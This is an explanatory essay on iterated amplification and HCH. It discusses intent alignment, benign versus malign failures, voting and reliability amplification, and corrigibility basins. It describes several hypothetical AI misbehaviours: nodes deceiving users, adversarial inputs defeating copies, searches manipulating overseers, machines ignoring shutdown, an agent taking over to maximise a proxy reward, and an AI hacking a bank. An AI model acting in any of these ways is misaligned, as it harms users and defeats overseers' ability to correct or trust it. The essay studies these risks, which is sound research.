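# What "trying to help" can mean for a tree of consulted agents

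## What does amplification's safety argument claim about "trying to help"?

Iterated amplification is a method for training AI systems on tasks that no person could carry out or check alone. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, developed it in essays from 2016 onwards and later tested a small version with two colleagues at the AI company OpenAI. A person answers hard questions with the help of many copies of an AI assistant. Engineers train a better assistant on those answers, the person works with copies of that one, and the cycle repeats. Christiano hoped this would produce AI that is both very capable and safe. The argument for safety depends on the claim that if the person and the assistants are all trying to help the user, then the system they form is trying to help her too, and so is the next assistant. The argument still holds if the system makes mistakes, even bad ones, but fails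 if the system works against its user.

Amplification is meant for tasks that lack a ready training signal, meaning the labels, scores or rewards from which a machine-learning system learns to tell good outputs from bad. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go and a person can label a photograph, but nobody can readily supply the right answers for a country's economic policy or the security of a large computer network. A system that had to wait years to see how its decisions turned out would learn very slowly. Developers therefore tend to reward a proxy, such as the satisfaction that users report, and a strong enough learner may then find that keeping up false appearances raises its score. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Cotra, 2018), a summary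 of Christiano's scheme, describes a trade-off: a system that closely copies human judgement is less likely to pursue the wrong thing, but it also stays near human ability. Amplification is meant to exceed human ability while still copying human judgement.

### Thirteen people and a question about savings

Suppose a user asks how she should invest her savings. An adviser could answer immediately, but he splits the question into three: how soon she will need the money and how much of it she could stand to lose; what the available investments cost and what they have returned; and how tax affects the choice. He gives each question to a helper, who asks three other helpers one further question each. The helper working on timing asks what large expenses the user expects, how secure her job is, and whether she has debts that cost more than an investment would earn. The nine people at the bottom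 answer directly. The three in the middle use those answers to write their own, which the adviser uses to write the advice.

That makes 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 people. The whole arrangement is called a tree, and each member, including the adviser at the root, is called a node. The nodes may be people or copies of a model.

Amplification makes a stronger system by splitting questions and consulting copies in this way. Christiano and his colleagues build only one level at a time. A human expert poses a fixed number of subquestions, one after another, and the current model answers each before the expert writes a final answer. The deeper tree comes from distillation, the other half of the cycle, in which engineers train one fast model to reproduce the slow composite's answers.

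Suppose the model already answers about as well as the adviser would on his own. The adviser with three copies of it then does the work of 1 + 3 = 4 people. After engineers train the model to answer as that team would, the adviser with three copies of the new model does the work of 1 + (3 × 4) = 13. Another round gives 40, and another 121. With three subquestions per node, a tree with d levels below the root has (3^(d+1) − 1)/2 nodes. Christiano and colleagues therefore describe the end product, if all goes well, as approximating an "exponentially large team of copies of H", where H is the human expert.

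The distilled model doesn't necessarily work the way the tree did. Engineers discard the tree after training, and the model may have learned shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. So even if the slow tree is trying to help the user, the fast model might not be, and vice versa.

Cotra compares the cycle to AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself Go. AlphaGo Zero used a neural network many times in a slow search for good moves, trained the network to predict what the search would choose, then searched again with the improved network. The comparison explains the mechanics well but is misleading about the goal, because Go has rules that settle who won, while amplification has no outside score that fixes what counts as a good answer. Christiano and colleagues say explicitly that the objective is only implicit in how the human expert coordinates the copies and combines what they report.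 So if a tree has an aim, it has to come from what the nodes do with the questions they receive.

The amplification experiments give no evidence about whether training preserves motives, because the problems were split by a hard-coded algorithm, which has no motives, instead of a person. The experiments tested the training cycle on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of example splits, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of worked examples. These results are decent evidence that the training cycle is stable on problems of this kind.

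Christiano also described an idealised version of the tree, which he named HCH, short for "Humans consulting HCH". HCH answers a question as a person would if that person could ask HCH questions, so the definition, like the name, refers to itself. Every helper in HCH has helpers, so the tree never ends, unlike the one in the savings example, which stops two levels below the adviser. Hubinger (2020) explains how HCH relates to training in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Amp(M) is a person answering questions with access to a model M. If engineers keep training M to imitate Amp(M), and the imitation is perfect, the process settles at a fixed point where M and Amp(M) give the same answers. That fixed point is HCH. Nobody will ever build it, because reaching it would take unlimited data, an infinitely large model and endless training time.

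HCH is still useful to think about because it removes the machine learning and leaves a question about people. Hubinger is optimistic because the tree is made up entirely of people, and its designers can control what those people do. The designers should then be able to ensure that all the pressure towards particular outcomes comes from the people, and none from, say, catchy ideas that spread through the tree on their own. He grants that the people might carry out a misaligned policy, by accident or on purpose. HCH therefore doesn't guarantee good intent, even in theory.

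### What Christiano means by "trying"

The argument's central phrase can be traced fairly exactly to Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), which calls an AI aligned with its operator when it is "trying to do what" the operator wants it to do. This criterion is usually called intent alignment, to distinguish it from broader uses of the word "alignment". It concerns the assistant's motives, not its knowledge or ability. On this account, an assistant that learns everything about its operator becomes a better assistant but no more aligned.

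Christiano adds that he intends the definition *de dicto* rather than *de re*, which are philosophers' terms for two ways of reading a sentence about what someone wants or tries to do. In his example, an assistant who thinks the operator likes apples goes to buy some, but the operator actually prefers oranges. Read *de re*, "what the operator wants" refers to the particular thing wanted, oranges, so the assistant is not trying to do what the operator wants. Read *de dicto*, the assistant is trying to do whatever the operator wants, but is wrong about what that is. Christiano counts this assistant as aligned. By the same standard, a helper who recommends shares because he believes the user wants long-term growth is aligned with her even if she wants a house deposit by spring.

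The *de dicto* reading requires the assistant to keep its aim of doing what the operator wants separate from its current guess about what that is, so that the guess can change without changing the aim. If the apple-buyer learns that the operator wants oranges, he buys oranges. A machine that only ever fetches apples would keep fetching them, even though its first trip would have looked the same to an observer.

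An aligned assistant also tries to do what the operator wants in finding out what the operator wants. It weighs how important the choice is, how sure it already is, and how annoying a question would be, and it may get that wrong as well. Christiano lists the other errors that an aligned assistant may make, to which the savings example gives some substance:

- It may misunderstand an instruction, or be wrong about what the operator wants at a particular moment. The user writes "my savings" and means everything except her emergency fund, and the assistant plans for the lot.
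- It may know too little about the world to see that an action has a bad side effect. The fund it recommends brings a large tax bill on withdrawal.
- It may see the side effect and not know that the operator would think it bad. The fund holds tobacco shares, and she would rather lose money than own them.
- It may build an unaligned AI while attempting to build an aligned one. Asked to automate her investing, it writes a trading program that ends up pursuing something else.

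The last of these is surprising because it means an aligned assistant can still produce the kind of system the programme exists to prevent. Christiano accepts this because he wants a narrow problem. He writes that a broader definition would be defensible but would include many subproblems that seem to him much less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques.

Christiano calls the definition "extremely imprecise", but he expects it to correspond to some sharper concept, which may only become clear after much more research. It is imprecise partly because there is no settled way to apply words like "intention", "incentive" and "motive" to an AI system. He rejects defining a system's motive as whatever its training rewarded, because evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness without giving each of them the motive of maximising it. He thinks "what H wants", where H is the operator,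 is even more problematic than "trying".

By rejecting the shortcut, he also rules out one argument for his own scheme, namely that a distilled model is trying to help simply because engineers trained it to match a tree that was trying to help.

Christiano also concedes, in brackets, that alignment becomes hard to talk about at very low levels of capability, because if an assistant cannot recognise or communicate with its operator, it may make no sense to ask whether the two are aligned. He had a single weak assistant in mind, but the remark also applies with some force to trees. The person at the bottom of the savings tree who is asked "What annual fee does this fund charge?" may be highly capable and still have no idea that a user exists.

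In a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano still defined intent alignment as an AI trying to do what its user wants, and called a system misaligned if it isn't trying to do that. Filan asked how such a system would be worse than a bad employee. Christiano thought the comparison was fair, but said the numbers would be different. If machines did nearly all the important thinking, it would be as if every human had ten bad employees. He also thought people would find it hard to take the work back, partly because the systems doing it could stop them.

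### Benign mistakes and malign failures

A bad output is a benign mistake if it comes from ignorance or lack of skill in a system that aims to help, and a malign failure if the system, or some process inside it, was working towards that output.

Suppose the savings tree tells the user to put everything into a fund with ruinous fees. The same advice could result from a benign mistake or a malign failure. The mistake is benign if a node at the bottom looked up the fee in an out-of-date table and reported a tenth of the true figure, and every node above reasoned sensibly from that number. If a node instead earns a commission from the fund's manager and reported the false fee so that the adviser would choose the fund, the failure is malign. This is true even if the other twelve nodes are honest, because the definition covers a process inside the system as well as the system as a whole.

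In his earlier essays, Christiano used "benign" for a system that optimises, so far as it optimises at all, in accordance with our preferences, and "malign" for one that actively optimises for something bad. He counted a window as benign, and he allowed that a benign system might cause a disaster through incompetence. The 2018 definition is stricter because it requires a system to be trying to help, which a window is not.

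So benign mistakes and malign failures do not cover every case. When a careless or indifferent system gives bad advice, its failure is neither benign nor malign, because it was not trying to help and was not working towards the harm. Christiano's definition would still count it as misaligned. This gap is small for human assistants, since most people who give advice have some attitude to the person they are advising. It could be large for a tree if a tree has no attitude to anyone.

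Developers of current AI systems care about much the same distinction. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in 2025 on its Alignment Science Blog that it would like to check whether a model's outputs appear benign and also whether the model arrives at them "for the right reason". That question concerns a single model, whose internal workings researchers can at least try to study. A tree has the workings of each node plus the messages that pass between them, and it is much less obvious where to look for its reasons.

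### The induction

Christiano's safety argument has the shape of a mathematical induction, in which one shows that a property holds at the start and that each step preserves it. In outline:

1. The first agent is trying to help.
2. If an assistant is trying to help, then so is the tree that a well-meaning person forms with copies of it.
3. If a tree is trying to help, then so is the model that engineers distil from it.

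If all of this holds, every later assistant is trying to help, no matter how many rounds the engineers run or how capable the assistants become. Christiano presented the argument as plausible, but he had not formalised it and was unsure whether anyone could do so completely.

The induction begins with the person who consults the assistants, and it depends on that person trying to help the user. Cotra imagines a first assistant that already has nearly human ability and handles emails and meeting schedules just as the person who trained it would. A commenter on her post called this misleading, citing Christiano's remarks elsewhere. In the experiments with toy problems, the model began by answering at random, and a model that answers at random is not trying to do anything. This is less of a problem than it looks, because the person can ignore nonsense from the assistants and answer alone, so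 the composite in the first round is effectively just the person.

Distillation poses a serious and familiar difficulty, because training checks whether a model's answers match the tree's, and a model might match them while pursuing some other objective. Hubinger discusses this under inner alignment, the question of whether a trained model is pursuing the objective its developers trained it on. For this reason, *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, expresses little confidence in imitation. In its account of the scheme, engineers would also reward the new model for conduct that the amplified system approves of, and the amplified system would audit the model's reasoning at random and heavily punish anything subversive. Whether such audits would work is an open and difficult question, but it arises for more or less any powerful model,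 whether or not a tree was used to train it.

Amplification raises its own problem because the property of trying to help has to pass from the members of a group to the group itself. Cotra expects this to happen because each copy of the assistant, in each individual decision, goes on acting as a human personal assistant would. That is a reason to trust the copies, but trusting the composite requires a further premise, and the general rule that a group has whatever good intentions its members have is false. The FAQ acknowledges this with an example in which an operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of well-meaning agents proposes increasing views as a subgoal, and another group takes it up without knowing its purpose and triple-counts all the views. The result is misaligned optimisation, even though every agent was aligned. According to the FAQ, how to preserve alignment robustly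 through amplification "remains an open question", and the property that Christiano hopes to carry from round to round is closer to corrigibility, which adds extreme caution about whether one is really being helpful.

It is also unclear what amplification has to preserve. Cotra asks for a way of combining the copies that "reliably avoids introducing misaligned optimization". A tree could meet that condition just by containing nothing that works towards harm, which is also how a window meets the older standard for being benign. An induction on that property would be a respectable argument, and perhaps an easier one to prove, but it would not establish that the tree is trying to help.

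That requires the tree to be capable of trying. Christiano's definition began with a human assistant, one person who keeps the operator in mind and can hold to an aim while changing his mind about how to achieve it. In the savings tree, the adviser fits that description, and perhaps some of the helpers do, though no node needs to see the whole problem. Suppose all thirteen people are doing their best with the questions they are given. Is the tree itself also trying to help the user, or are there only thirteen people trying and the advice that results?

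## Why does the argument need mistakes and malign failures to differ in kind?

The induction needs a property that each round of amplification preserves, and amplification does not by itself preserve a low rate of bad answers. Suppose each of the thirteen people in the savings tree makes a mistake 1% of the time, independently of the others, and any one mistake spoils the advice. The probability that all thirteen get their part right is 0.99^13, or 87.8%, so the tree gives bad advice 12.2% of the time.

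Each further level of helpers makes the tree less reliable:

| Nodes in the tree | Chance of bad advice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 3.9% |
| 13 | 12.2% |
| 40 | 33.1% |
| 121 | 70.4% |
| 364 | 97.4% |

Making nodes more careful only postpones the problem to larger trees. In a tree of 10,000 nodes that each err independently 0.1% of the time, all of them avoid error only about once in 22,000 attempts.

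Some mistakes would not spoil the answer. The adviser may notice that a fee looks wrong, or the mistake may concern a tax rule that makes no difference to this user. If only one mistake in ten did any damage, the savings tree would fail 1.3% of the time. But amplification has to produce trees large enough to do what no person could, and a tree of 10,000 people who each err 1% of the time would almost certainly fail even if only one mistake in ten did damage.

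A property that every round preserves is an inductive invariant. "Gives bad advice at most 1% of the time" is not one, since a single round raises the rate to 3.9%. "Is trying to help" may be one, but only if mistakes, however many, do not add up to a malign failure. A helper who misreads a table of fees is still trying to help, and so are twelve others who rely on what he found. If "malign" meant "wrong very often", a growing tree would gradually become malign as its error rate rose through the values in the table, and the induction would fail.

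### Voting and shared errors

Engineers often deal with unreliable parts by using several of them. Suppose three people separately answer each question in the savings tree, and the majority answer is used. A position now fails only if at least two of its three people are wrong, which happens with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The whole tree, which now has 39 people, fails about 0.4% of the time.

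This tree fails less often than any one of its members, so the gain can build up. If engineers distil the tree into a model that also fails 0.4% of the time, and put three copies of the model in each of the thirteen positions, the next tree fails about 0.06% of the time. The failure rate also falls from any other starting rate below roughly 2.6%. With voting, then, "fails less than 2.6% of the time" is an inductive invariant after all, and the safety argument could in principle work without considering motives. But it would need independent errors and questions on which sound answers agree.

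Christiano calls his version of this idea reliability amplification. He models an unreliable agent as one that follows an aligned policy with probability 1 − ε and an adversarial policy with probability ε. He uses himself as an example. He might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn one day in a million, and he would like a group of copies of himself to act on that urge only one day in a billion. He counts only malign failures here, so a copy that gives a bad answer while trying to help has not failed in this sense. Christiano therefore already assumes the difference between mistakes and malign failures when he sets up the problem.

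In Christiano's procedure, three agents talk, each proposes an action, and each votes for every proposal it approves of. The group then picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. The talking matters because open-ended questions rarely have a single right answer, and three good advisers might recommend three different funds. In an extreme case Christiano gives, an agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If agents with good answers cannot recognise each other's as good, voting cannot bring the failure rate below 1%.

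The probability that one of the three agents is adversarial is about 3ε. If the group then chose blindly among the three proposals, it would pick the bad one a third of the time, which brings the failure rate back to ε. All of the benefit therefore comes from the aligned agents' ability to spot a bad proposal better than chance. They may lose that ability if the adversarial agent is much cleverer than they are, and Christiano says that the scheme needs agents of roughly equal ability.

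Weighting the votes by past accuracy doesn't solve this. Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, show that when voters choose independently between two equally likely options, the best rule weights each voter in proportion to log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's chance of being right. So a helper who is right 99% of the time should overrule two who are right 90% of the time. But a helper who wants to sell a bad fund, unlike a careless one, can time his errors. He can give accurate answers for months and then lie when the user is about to invest, so his record would give him a heavy vote just when he should have none.

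Improving reliability also takes time, because the agents argue when they could have been thinking. Christiano expected capability amplification to make agents more capable but less reliable, and reliability amplification to do the reverse. He hoped that engineers could alternate the two and end up with agents that were better in both respects, which he thought quite plausible but far from certain. If this failed, he thought cascading failures could be fatal to the attempt to build a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones.

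Shared errors are the bigger difficulty. If the three people in each position always err together, voting changes nothing and the savings tree still fails 12.2% of the time. If each person errs 1% of the time and only a tenth of those errors are shared by everyone in the position, the tree fails 1.6% of the time, four times as often as with independent errors. Adding voters can't bring that rate below 1.3%, because voting doesn't remove shared errors, which accumulate as the tree grows.

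Copies of one model are likely to share many errors. A textbook by the French AI safety centre CeSIA illustrates reliability amplification with three instances of the same language model that each diagnose a patient from the same symptoms, then decide by majority vote. The vote would catch their random errors, but if the model learned something false about a disease in training, all three instances learned it. *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks*, a personal research note, makes a similar point about MAKER, a system that used voting to complete a million steps without an error. MAKER could check its work by deterministic rules. According to the note, when a language model has to do the checking, the main constraint is getting sufficiently independent checks.

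Copies can make the same mistake without colluding. Three honest helpers who look up a fee in the same out-of-date table will all report the same false figure, whereas a helper who earns a commission may well be the only one of three to get it wrong. Correlated errors are a good reason to expect that a vote won't help, but on their own they are poor evidence about anyone's motives.

### Inputs that make a node misbehave

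An average error rate can hide questions that most copies get wrong. If three copies are each wrong 60% of the time on some question, majority voting raises the error rate to 64.8%. When a reader raised this problem, Christiano replied that he counts a policy as benign only if it is benign on every input. He treats protection against bad inputs as a separate task, which he calls security amplification.

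Christiano would measure success by how hard a bad input is to find, since an input that nobody could find in practice would do little harm. In one of his examples, an agent goes wrong whenever it reads a particular phrase. Copies of the agent share the weakness, so an attacker who knows the phrase can defeat any number of them. He proposed splitting up the input as well as the question. Each node sees a small piece, such as a single word, and other nodes work out the meaning by asking about the pieces, so no node needs to read the whole phrase.

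Suppose a fund's brochure is so persuasive that anyone who reads it recommends the fund. In the savings tree, one helper could extract the fee, another the past returns and a third the conditions for withdrawal, so the adviser would never see the brochure. The brochure's author would have to find a set of facts that misled the tree, which is harder than finding words that persuade a reader.

Christiano later added that this technique could not work on its own, though he still thought the general approach plausible. One objection is that many small, harmless steps can together carry out almost any computation. An attacker might therefore write an input that works like a program, and the tree could run it without any node misbehaving. Narrow views could make this worse, because a node that sees only one word can't tell that the document is an attack.

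Splitting tasks so finely might also lose the helpfulness that the argument is meant to preserve. Wei Dai, in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, notes that Christiano's approach depends on people having a notion of being helpful to the user and keeping her in control, and on amplification preserving that notion. He compares this with translation. A good translator relies on a feel for both languages that she cannot fully break down into steps, so a tree whose nodes each handle only a few words may translate worse than she does. If people recognise manipulation by a similar feel, such a tree may be worse at that too.

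### Corrigibility as a yes-or-no property

Voting can remove independent errors, and splitting up inputs may make some shared weaknesses harder to exploit. Something in the tree has to notice the shared errors that remain and try to correct them. Christiano (2017) argues in *Corrigibility* that a system with the right disposition will do this. In his broad sense, a system is corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct its mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing, and remain in control of it.

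Christiano observes that most agents would rather build successors that share their own preferences. If such an agent has a slightly distorted version of what its overseer wants, its successor is likely to inherit the distortion and perhaps add to it. A corrigible agent would rather build successors that share the overseer's preferences. It may be wrong about what those are, but it knows that the overseer would want those errors reduced. So a range of imperfect agents ends up moving in the same direction, towards what Christiano calls a "broad basin of attraction". He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam, where any slip is a fall.

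Christiano applies the same reasoning to amplification. As agents combine into more powerful ones, their values may drift, but a compound agent will keep trying to correct the drift unless it becomes large enough to disrupt corrigibility. He thinks this makes it coherent to treat "benign" as an inductive invariant, and to reason as though it were a yes-or-no property, even though the concept is slippery. He adds that he should have argued for corrigibility instead of benignity all along.

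As an invented example, suppose each round adds one unit of drift, the tree corrects 20% of the drift it already has, and a tree with more than ten units stops correcting itself. Drift then settles at five units, and a tree that starts a round with ten ends it with nine, so "has at most ten units of drift" is an inductive invariant. If the tree corrects only 5% a round, drift passes ten units in the fourteenth round and then grows unchecked. In general, the invariant holds if a tree at the threshold corrects at least as much drift as the next round adds.

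On this picture, mistakes and malign failures can differ in kind even though drift is a matter of degree. A tree with nine units of drift and a tree with eleven may give much the same answers today. But in the first version of the example, drift in the first tree falls back towards five, while drift in the second grows every round. The safety argument needs such a threshold, and it needs ordinary mistakes to leave the tree below it.

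In some designs for helpful machines, mistakes and malign failures don't differ in kind. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a machine tries to maximise a person's reward function without knowing what it is, and treats the person's actions as evidence about it. An instruction to shut down is then evidence that carrying on would be bad, which gives the machine a reason to obey. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes scenarios in which a programmer has made an error in the set of reward functions that the machine considers. That error can remove the machine's incentive to follow the instruction, so an innocent mistake can lead directly to a machine that ignores attempts to shut it down.

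Christiano expected problems like this in any machine that defers only as a means to some further goal, because a slight difference in values can turn it and its overseer into adversaries. He prefers an agent that acts on the overseer's short-term preferences, including her preference for being able to turn it off. Such an agent shuts down because the overseer wants it to, and it doesn't need an accurate model of her values to work out that she wants this or to predict that she doesn't want to be lied to.

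He calls the account a simplification and "not at all formal", and he gives roughly even odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people could state in advance and that would matter in analysing AI systems. He also grants that a system that learns to be corrigible through training may not stay corrigible on unfamiliar inputs, so corrigibility cannot by itself protect against failures of reliability. This makes the argument somewhat circular, because corrigibility is supposed to keep errors from accumulating but needs protection from the errors that make a node stop being corrigible.

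### Is there really a basin?

The basin is central to a proposal by Max Harms, another AI safety researcher, to train AI systems to have corrigibility as their only goal. *0. CAST* (Harms, 2024) argues that an almost-corrigible AI will tend to assist people who try to make it more corrigible, because it has no goals of its own to protect. Unlike Christiano, Harms does not expect corrigibility to emerge automatically in a system trained to satisfy people's local preferences.

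In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Jeremy Gillen (2025) accepts that the picture is intuitive but thinks it leads people to expect too much. Gillen compares developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake but have to promise that their ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests will expose leaks and poor handling, which the builders can fix. Once the tests stop finding faults, the builders have to work out from theory what salt, rust and large waves will do. Gillen thinks AI developers lack that kind of theory. They can train away the bad behaviour they see, but they can't tell whether they have removed its cause or only taught the system to pass the test.

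For AI, the storm is the point at which a system has run large research projects, improved itself and thought hard about its own aims. Gillen's examples of hidden flaws come from human psychology. A person may follow a habit for years and drop it after asking whether he endorses it. Someone who behaves well by imagining a mentor's approval may learn the mentor's blind spots and do things the mentor wouldn't notice. An almost-corrigible system might be willing to report such flaws, but like its developers, it would be guessing about its own future. Gillen concludes from cases like these that corrigibility is nearly certain not to survive the change.

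One reader asked why a system couldn't start to run into a problem and report it while it still wanted to help. Gillen granted that this could happen, but thought most of his examples were more sudden, since people who notice that they don't endorse a habit tend to notice all at once. Others replied that people often take a long time to change a habit they have stopped endorsing, and that people tend to lose religious faith in stages. Gillen conceded some of this, but still argued that there are many routes from an unnoticed flaw to a system that no longer wants to help, and that these are often fast and hard to catch.

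Another reader defended the basin on different grounds, arguing that a machine that reasons well about what people want will treat every correction as evidence. Enough new evidence should always be able to change its mind, just as people would revise their beliefs if the sun stopped rising in the east. As the machine became more capable, it would find more of its own errors. Gillen answered that such a machine behaves corrigibly only for a while, because it will eventually learn enough to discount further corrections. The defender thought this reasonable, since a machine that understands people well enough should not defer indefinitely to someone who keeps contradicting herself. But corrigibility is meant to cover the case where the machine is confident and wrong, and Carey's scenarios suggest that a small design error can cause this.

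Harms has since acknowledged that the metaphor hides a serious difficulty, because a small change to a mind can make a large change to how corrigible it is. Others have pointed out that a basin has to slope inwards in every direction, and a neural network can change in millions of directions. One reply is that training moves a network in relatively few of them. Christiano had made a similar point in 2017. He conceded that some small changes would stop an agent from being corrigible, and said that the task was to design agents for which the likely changes are safe.

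Gillen is writing about developers who improve an AI over many versions, while Christiano's claim about amplification concerns a tree that corrects itself. The objection still applies, because a tree can correct only the drift that its nodes detect. In the invented example, suppose no node can see a tenth of each round's drift. The visible part settles down as before, but the invisible part keeps growing, and the total drift passes ten units after about 55 rounds. This seems to me the most damaging version of the criticism, since copies of one model are likely to have the same blind spots. A tree could be well inside the basin for many rounds and still leave, though this doesn't refute the idea that the basin exists.

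### Motivation and competence

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, described the same distinction as a way of dividing up the work, in a comment on Christiano's definition of intent alignment. He read Christiano as proposing that researchers first build a system that is trying to do what people want, and then make it competent enough to succeed. A more familiar division is to define the desired behaviour and then work out how to get it. The division Shah described fits the induction, in which competence rises with every round and the motive stays the same.

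The division also suggests a test, which is whether greater ability would fix the failure. If the savings tree recommends a ruinous fund because of an out-of-date table, a more competent tree would find the right figure and give better advice. If it recommends the fund because a helper earns a commission, a more competent helper would lie to the user more convincingly. Greater ability tends to fix benign mistakes and make malign failures worse. Since amplification provides greater ability, the argument has a strong reason to treat them differently.

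Two readers objected to Shah's comment. One worried that the division moves urgent problems, such as helping people to understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation, into the "competence" part and implies that they can wait. Another asked about a machine that infers what people want from how they behave, but starts with false assumptions about human behaviour and so infers something entirely wrong. It is unclear whether that machine is trying to help but mistaken about how, or is pursuing something else. If nobody can tell these cases apart, it is hard to be confident that amplification keeps a system trying to help.

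As a rough test, Christiano excludes from alignment any failure that would also occur if a trustworthy human, or a large group of humans, took the AI's place. This works well for a single assistant but less well for a tree. An ordinary company could easily triple-count its YouTube views, so the test would seem to exclude that failure, but the FAQ on Christiano's research counts it as misaligned optimisation.

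Stuart Armstrong, in *ALBA*, goes further and denies that "aligned" has a meaning apart from capacity, which is roughly what Shah calls competence. ALBA was an early version of Christiano's scheme, and Armstrong thought it good in practice but confused in principle. He imagines a reward function, r, that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in the few unusual ones people have thought of. A person trains a weak agent, engineers increase its capacity, the stronger agent trains the next one, and so on. At best, the agents' rewards get closer and closer to r.

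Eventually one of the agents is powerful enough to take over, and it does so with the full agreement of the agent that trained it, because they have the same objective. It then pushes the world into circumstances that nobody considered and maximises r there, probably with disastrous results. Armstrong asks when the agents stopped being aligned. In one sense it was at the last step, when the harm occurred, and in another it was at the first, when the person trained an agent on a reward that was right only in ordinary conditions. Every round preserved the objective, and the harm came from the increase in capacity.

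On Christiano's account, these agents were never aligned. They want r, which happened to coincide with what people want, so they are like the machine that fetches apples regardless of what its operator likes. A corrigible agent would find out whether people wanted such drastic changes to the world before making them. I think this is a good answer, but accepting it means giving up the idea that we can recognise an aligned agent by how it behaves while it is weak, because in ordinary circumstances an agent that wants r and an agent that wants whatever the user wants could give the same answers to every question.

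## Why might a tree's intent be nothing more than a disposition?

We can look for a single assistant's aim in at least one mind, but a tree has many minds, and perhaps none of them grasps the plan the tree carries out. Saying that the tree is trying to help might then describe only a disposition, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. Salt tends to dissolve in water, but we don't think it is trying to. On this deflationary view, a tree that is trying to help is just a tree that tends to give helpful answers, and there is no further fact about what it aims at.

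### People who live for a day

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, provided much of the material for this view in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), though he doesn't hold it himself. He had asked Christiano what a large tree would look like before distillation. Christiano described people who each live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, without anyone knowing the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". The limit is one day because engineers need many examples of people at work and could not collect enough if each example took a month.

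The name comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who speaks only English sits in a room and follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols so well that people outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker. Searle argued that neither the man nor anything else in the room understands Chinese. Yudkowsky reverses the argument. He thinks the whole room can understand Chinese even though the man can't, so a property of the parts, such as not understanding Chinese, may not hold for the whole. He sees no reason to expect "aligned" to carry over any more reliably. If the room orders a meal in Chinese, the man can't make the order reflect his own taste in food.

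Yudkowsky's test case is Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training a neural network. It takes account of how the slope of the network's error changes as the network's adjustable numbers change, without writing out the full table of those changes (the Hessian). For a network with a million adjustable numbers, that table would have a trillion entries.

A tree can easily carry out the sums. Suppose a toy network has two adjustable numbers, x and y, and its error is x² + xy + 2y². The slope of the error is (2x + y, x + 4y). One node works out the slope where x and y are both 1 and gets (3, 5). Another does the same with x raised to 1.1 and gets (3.2, 5.1). A third subtracts the first answer from the second, divides by 0.1 and gets (2, 1), which describes how the slope changes as x changes. None of these nodes needs to know what a neural network is, or whether this one will design medicines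 or poisons.

But somebody had already decided which sums to do. Yudkowsky asks how the tree could invent the method if each node lasts only one day, starts it knowing only arithmetic, and might understand algebra by the evening. The everyday idea of acceleration gives people some grasp of a second derivative, but he doubts that any metaphor would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimisation in an engineering design. He therefore expects the nodes to succeed only if they are, in effect, operating a computer whose program they don't understand. Letting them break the rules when their consciences object wouldn't help, because they couldn't tell whether the calculation served good or evil.

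If a person's good will applies only to what she understands, and no node understands the plan, then no node's good will can be the plan's aim. The nodes may all be kind people, but their kindness has no more influence on the result than the man's taste has on the restaurant order. The tree's intent then seems to be only a tendency to produce good answers.

Yudkowsky, by contrast, worries that the program the nodes unknowingly run might be a powerful AI with bad aims. If the tree contained a search for whatever output wins the most approval from the nodes, and that search were much smarter than they are, he would expect it to find ways of manipulating them. This failure would be malign even though the people in the tree mean well, so something in the tree would have to have an aim. His reversal of Searle allows for this, since if a room can understand Chinese that nobody inside it understands,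 a tree can presumably have an aim that nobody inside it has.

Another of his examples supports the deflationary view better. A neural network plays Go, and its moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. Someone trains a second network to jump straight to the state that the first would reach after 100 steps, runs that one for longer, and repeats the process. He is confident that the result will go on trying to win because the original was. But if the original stops improving, and nothing outside the network scores its moves, the result settles wherever the process takes it. Saying that it is still trying to win adds nothing to that description. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as she likes, but he didn't think this a strong objection because he expects people who think for long enough to reach good enough answers.

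### Splitting up the skill of being helpful

In Yudkowsky's example, the nodes lack knowledge of mathematics. Wei Dai's translation example concerns a skill that people have but can't fully break down into steps. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano credits Dai with the example and accepts that a tree would lose such skills, but proposes to split tasks up anyway. After enough rounds, the tree may know no French and have to recommend a dictionary.

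Dai thinks being helpful depends on similar knowledge. When he tries to help someone, he draws on what he knows about her, and about people generally, to work out what her request means. He then looks for an action that balances the request against her values and leaves her in control. He can't fully explain how he does this. Suppose the user in the savings example writes that she doesn't want to lose sleep over her money. An adviser would take this as a remark about risk, but a node given only the word "sleep" might supply facts about insomnia.

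Dai expected a tree of such nodes to be too literal and often to miss ambiguity in requests. In his example, a user asks her AI to make some money, and it hacks into a bank without being caught because it doesn't know that she would think this wrong. Christiano called this a failure of competence. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the theft because it knew she would object, but not if it understood her morals poorly. Dai later said that he had seriously misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility.

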